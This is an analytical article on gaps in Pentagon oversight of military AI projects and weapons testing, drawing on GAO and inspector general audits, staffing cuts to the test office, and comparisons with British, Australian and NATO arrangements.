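| Any step to apply the tenet on governance | All ten had taken one |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had them or had begun to set them up |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | Seven expected it, three did not know |
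| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |

The last two rows matter most because they concern the system itself rather than its paperwork. A component can name an oversight board in its guidance and still field a camera without anyone counting what it misses. The answers about risk are harder to interpret, because the four offices that had identified none may have harmless software or may not have looked for risks.

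According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, noted that some of the projects were at an early stage. That may excuse some of the uncertainty about monitoring, but it is a weaker excuse for missing requirements, which a team is supposed to write first.

GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, and it acknowledged that they cannot show how common these gaps are. They make up less than 3% of the 378 known projects. Even in a random sample of ten, finding a gap in four would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers also come from people working on the projects, who may overestimate their own safeguards. The survey closed about five months before the January 2026 strategy required the department to move faster, so it cannot show what the strategy changed.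 It does establish that the gaps exist, since at least four projects lacked requirements that matched the tenets and at least three had an official who could not say whether anyone would keep watching the system.

Some components described obstacles that new staff alone would not remove. The Marine Corps said that it could not use the responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Its buyers would have to settle that disclosure problem in the contract.

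GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the audit appeared. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI staff and collaboration, which were still open in May.

### A policy that came late

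Confusion over who was responsible for AI policy began before the January strategy and the staffing cuts of 2025. In February 2022 the deputy secretary of defense gave officials until 1 June to issue a directive defining the new AI office's role. When the Pentagon's inspector general checked in June 2024, the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of people to publish policy.

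In their 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's governance, the DoD Inspector General's inspectors originally planned to also examine how the office bought and developed AI. They were so concerned about the missing policy that they limited the evaluation to that issue. Officials from the AI office and the chief information officer's staff told them that the lack of this policy had caused confusion about the AI office's role.

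The inspectors made two recommendations in November 2024. They closed the first, to publish a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy, because officials had just approved one. The second, to issue the two policy documents, a directive and an accompanying instruction, stayed open. GAO's October 2026 audit cites the directive as part of current policy, so the Pentagon eventually issued it. Whether it issued the instruction is unconfirmed.

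### The office that oversees weapon tests

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. It reports to Congress every year on the tests it oversees. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that no statute required and to cut its civilian staff. The table shows the office's authorized civilian posts, as listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

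| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on how many staff the office had before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defence official quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Both articles report that the order left room for 30 civilians. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, mostly in space and cyber, while land warfare had regained one.

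The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the office removed 90 programmes, but it appears from GAO's yearly figures to be the number left afterwards. Staff said the office removed some programmes that had been cancelled or merged, and others that it decided no longer needed oversight. By GAO's figures, the office went from about three programmes for each authorised civilian post to almost six, then to about four after the partial recovery. The peak would have been nearly nine if the number of programmes had not fallen.

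The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made classified work harder. They also feared that the armed services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for new equipment, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

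These officers know the work best, but they also have an interest in the size of their office, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to measure a risk of undocumented faults. The published findings do not include an example of a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. The audit covers weapons in general, so it applies to AI only indirectly. Learned systems need more testing after each update, and an officer with twice as many programmes has less time to check whether anyone did it.

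Hegseth justified the cuts by saying an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries can explain only a small part of that saving, which divided among the 59 posts removed in GAO's table comes to over $5 million each. Most of it would presumably come from contractors and other support, which supplied some of the analysis and data the remaining staff relied on.

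The Pentagon gave GAO only technical comments on the audit and did not immediately answer questions from Breaking Defense. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Congress had told the test office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of this year's spending law, and that the office had not done so by May. In June the office was analysing its own workload after an inquiry from Congress. Its findings could support Hegseth if they show that the reduced office still examines the weapons that matter most.

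### British, Australian and NATO arrangements

Britain relies on named officers in each defence organisation. Under the policy JSP 936, 17 organisations have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These organisations include the Army, the Royal Navy, the nuclear weapons manufacturer and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Each officer must ensure that the organisation has suitable processes and must submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check.

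The officers have less power than their title suggests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says that they do not develop, test or certify systems, and do not have full control over their organisations. Project teams manage most risks themselves and pass the serious ones upwards, and the officers are accountable for whether there is a route for doing so. An organisation could therefore have a sound yearly statement even though one of its targeting aids was badly tested, if the team running the aid did not recognise the risk as serious.

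The ministry calls its progress "formative". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance or training on AI ethics, and some were setting up groups to maintain oversight when a system passes from researchers and buyers to the units that use it. Officers without a dedicated team often borrowed experts who had other jobs, and in their statements these officers stressed the value of permanent support. An ethics panel that includes outside critics has met ten times since 2021, but it gives advice and does not approve projects. The ministry assessed how well its organisations had adopted these practices and did not examine the wider effects of AI, so its account is not evidence that the practices prevented mistakes.

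In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Australia's government similarly described controls spread across a weapon's life, from design and testing through training and use to evaluation afterwards. Article 36 also requires Australia to review whether new weapons are legal. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published in 2021 by Australia's defence science agency, adds a checklist and a way to record who is responsible for each ethical risk, but it is a technical report and does not bind the armed forces.

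International commitments also cover the lifecycle. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI call for testing and assurance within defined uses across a system's life cycle. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has similar wording and asks senior officials to oversee uses with serious consequences. Neither text creates an inspector who can reject a country's weapon. Each government applies the principles to itself, so their effect depends on the national office responsible for them.

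### Too few people or too little authority

The simplest explanation for the American gaps is a shortage of people. It fits the council's lapse, which officials blamed on other work, and the test officers' complaints about their workload. Officials in GAO's survey said that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help in applying them. British officers report much the same. If this is the main cause, filling vacancies would be a cheap fix, at least for a division with seven empty posts.

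More staff would not have given anyone the power to stop the four projects without matching requirements. Czyz told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" rather than a department instruction, and the inspector general's report describes the toolkit for applying them as voluntary. A full division of ten could have advised those teams sooner and more often, but the teams could have ignored the advice.

Oversight bodies differ a good deal in what they can do when they find a problem:

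| Arrangement | Who approves or answers | What that person or body can do |
|---|---|---|
| US review of autonomous weapons | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding | Withhold approval, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
| US responsible AI tenets | Each component, with guidance from the AI office | Advise and coordinate |
| US operational test office | Its director | Oversee tests and report to Congress; the middle tier is outside its formal mandate |
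| British JSP 936 | A senior officer in each organisation | Require processes and evidence, and pass serious risks upwards |
| NATO principles and the 2023 declaration | Each government | Apply them to its own forces |

The division's position inside the Pentagon also weakens it. AI officials told GAO that its task is to speed adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. These tasks can conflict when a test shows that a popular tool is unreliable. Staff then have to decide whether the test is a safeguard or a barrier, and the January strategy rewards speed. In August 2025 the department also moved the AI office from under the deputy secretary to under the research and engineering chief, so a warning now has to pass through another level to reach the deputy secretary.

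Authority without enough staff would not work either. If the division had to approve all 378 known projects every year, three people working 220 days each would have less than two days per project, and ten people would have about six. They would either delay harmless office software or approve weapons they had not examined. If 40 of the projects could contribute to the use of force and the division reviewed only those, three people could spend about 16 days on each, and ten could spend 55. A small office could use a veto sensibly if it applied only to those projects and components checked the rest.

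The two explanations are connected, because a body without authority struggles to keep its staff. Hegseth could order the test office to shrink even though its job includes telling Congress when his department's weapons do not work. GAO asked whether the test office's director has enough power to decide how many staff and what kind of leaders the office needs. It also asked whether the law should require oversight of middle-tier programmes, a question that hiring more staff would not settle.

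For responsible AI, the lack of authority looks like a deeper problem than the lack of staff, since even a fully staffed division would have depended on persuasion. The test office has a mandate from Congress and a long record, so its loss of staff is the more direct problem. A record of what happened when overseers objected would be better evidence. More staff would probably be enough if programmes regularly made changes after a warning, but if they ignored warnings without consequence, Congress would need to give overseers the power to stop programmes.

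Such records are scarce. Officials have declined to say which weapons went through the senior review. The campaign group POGO says it created its archive of test reports because the test office's annual reports and lists of programmes have become much harder for the public to find. Congress could ask each oversight body to report every year how many programmes it told to change or wait, and how many did. The details could go in a classified annex where necessary, and the totals alone would show whether the body ever tells programmes to change or wait.
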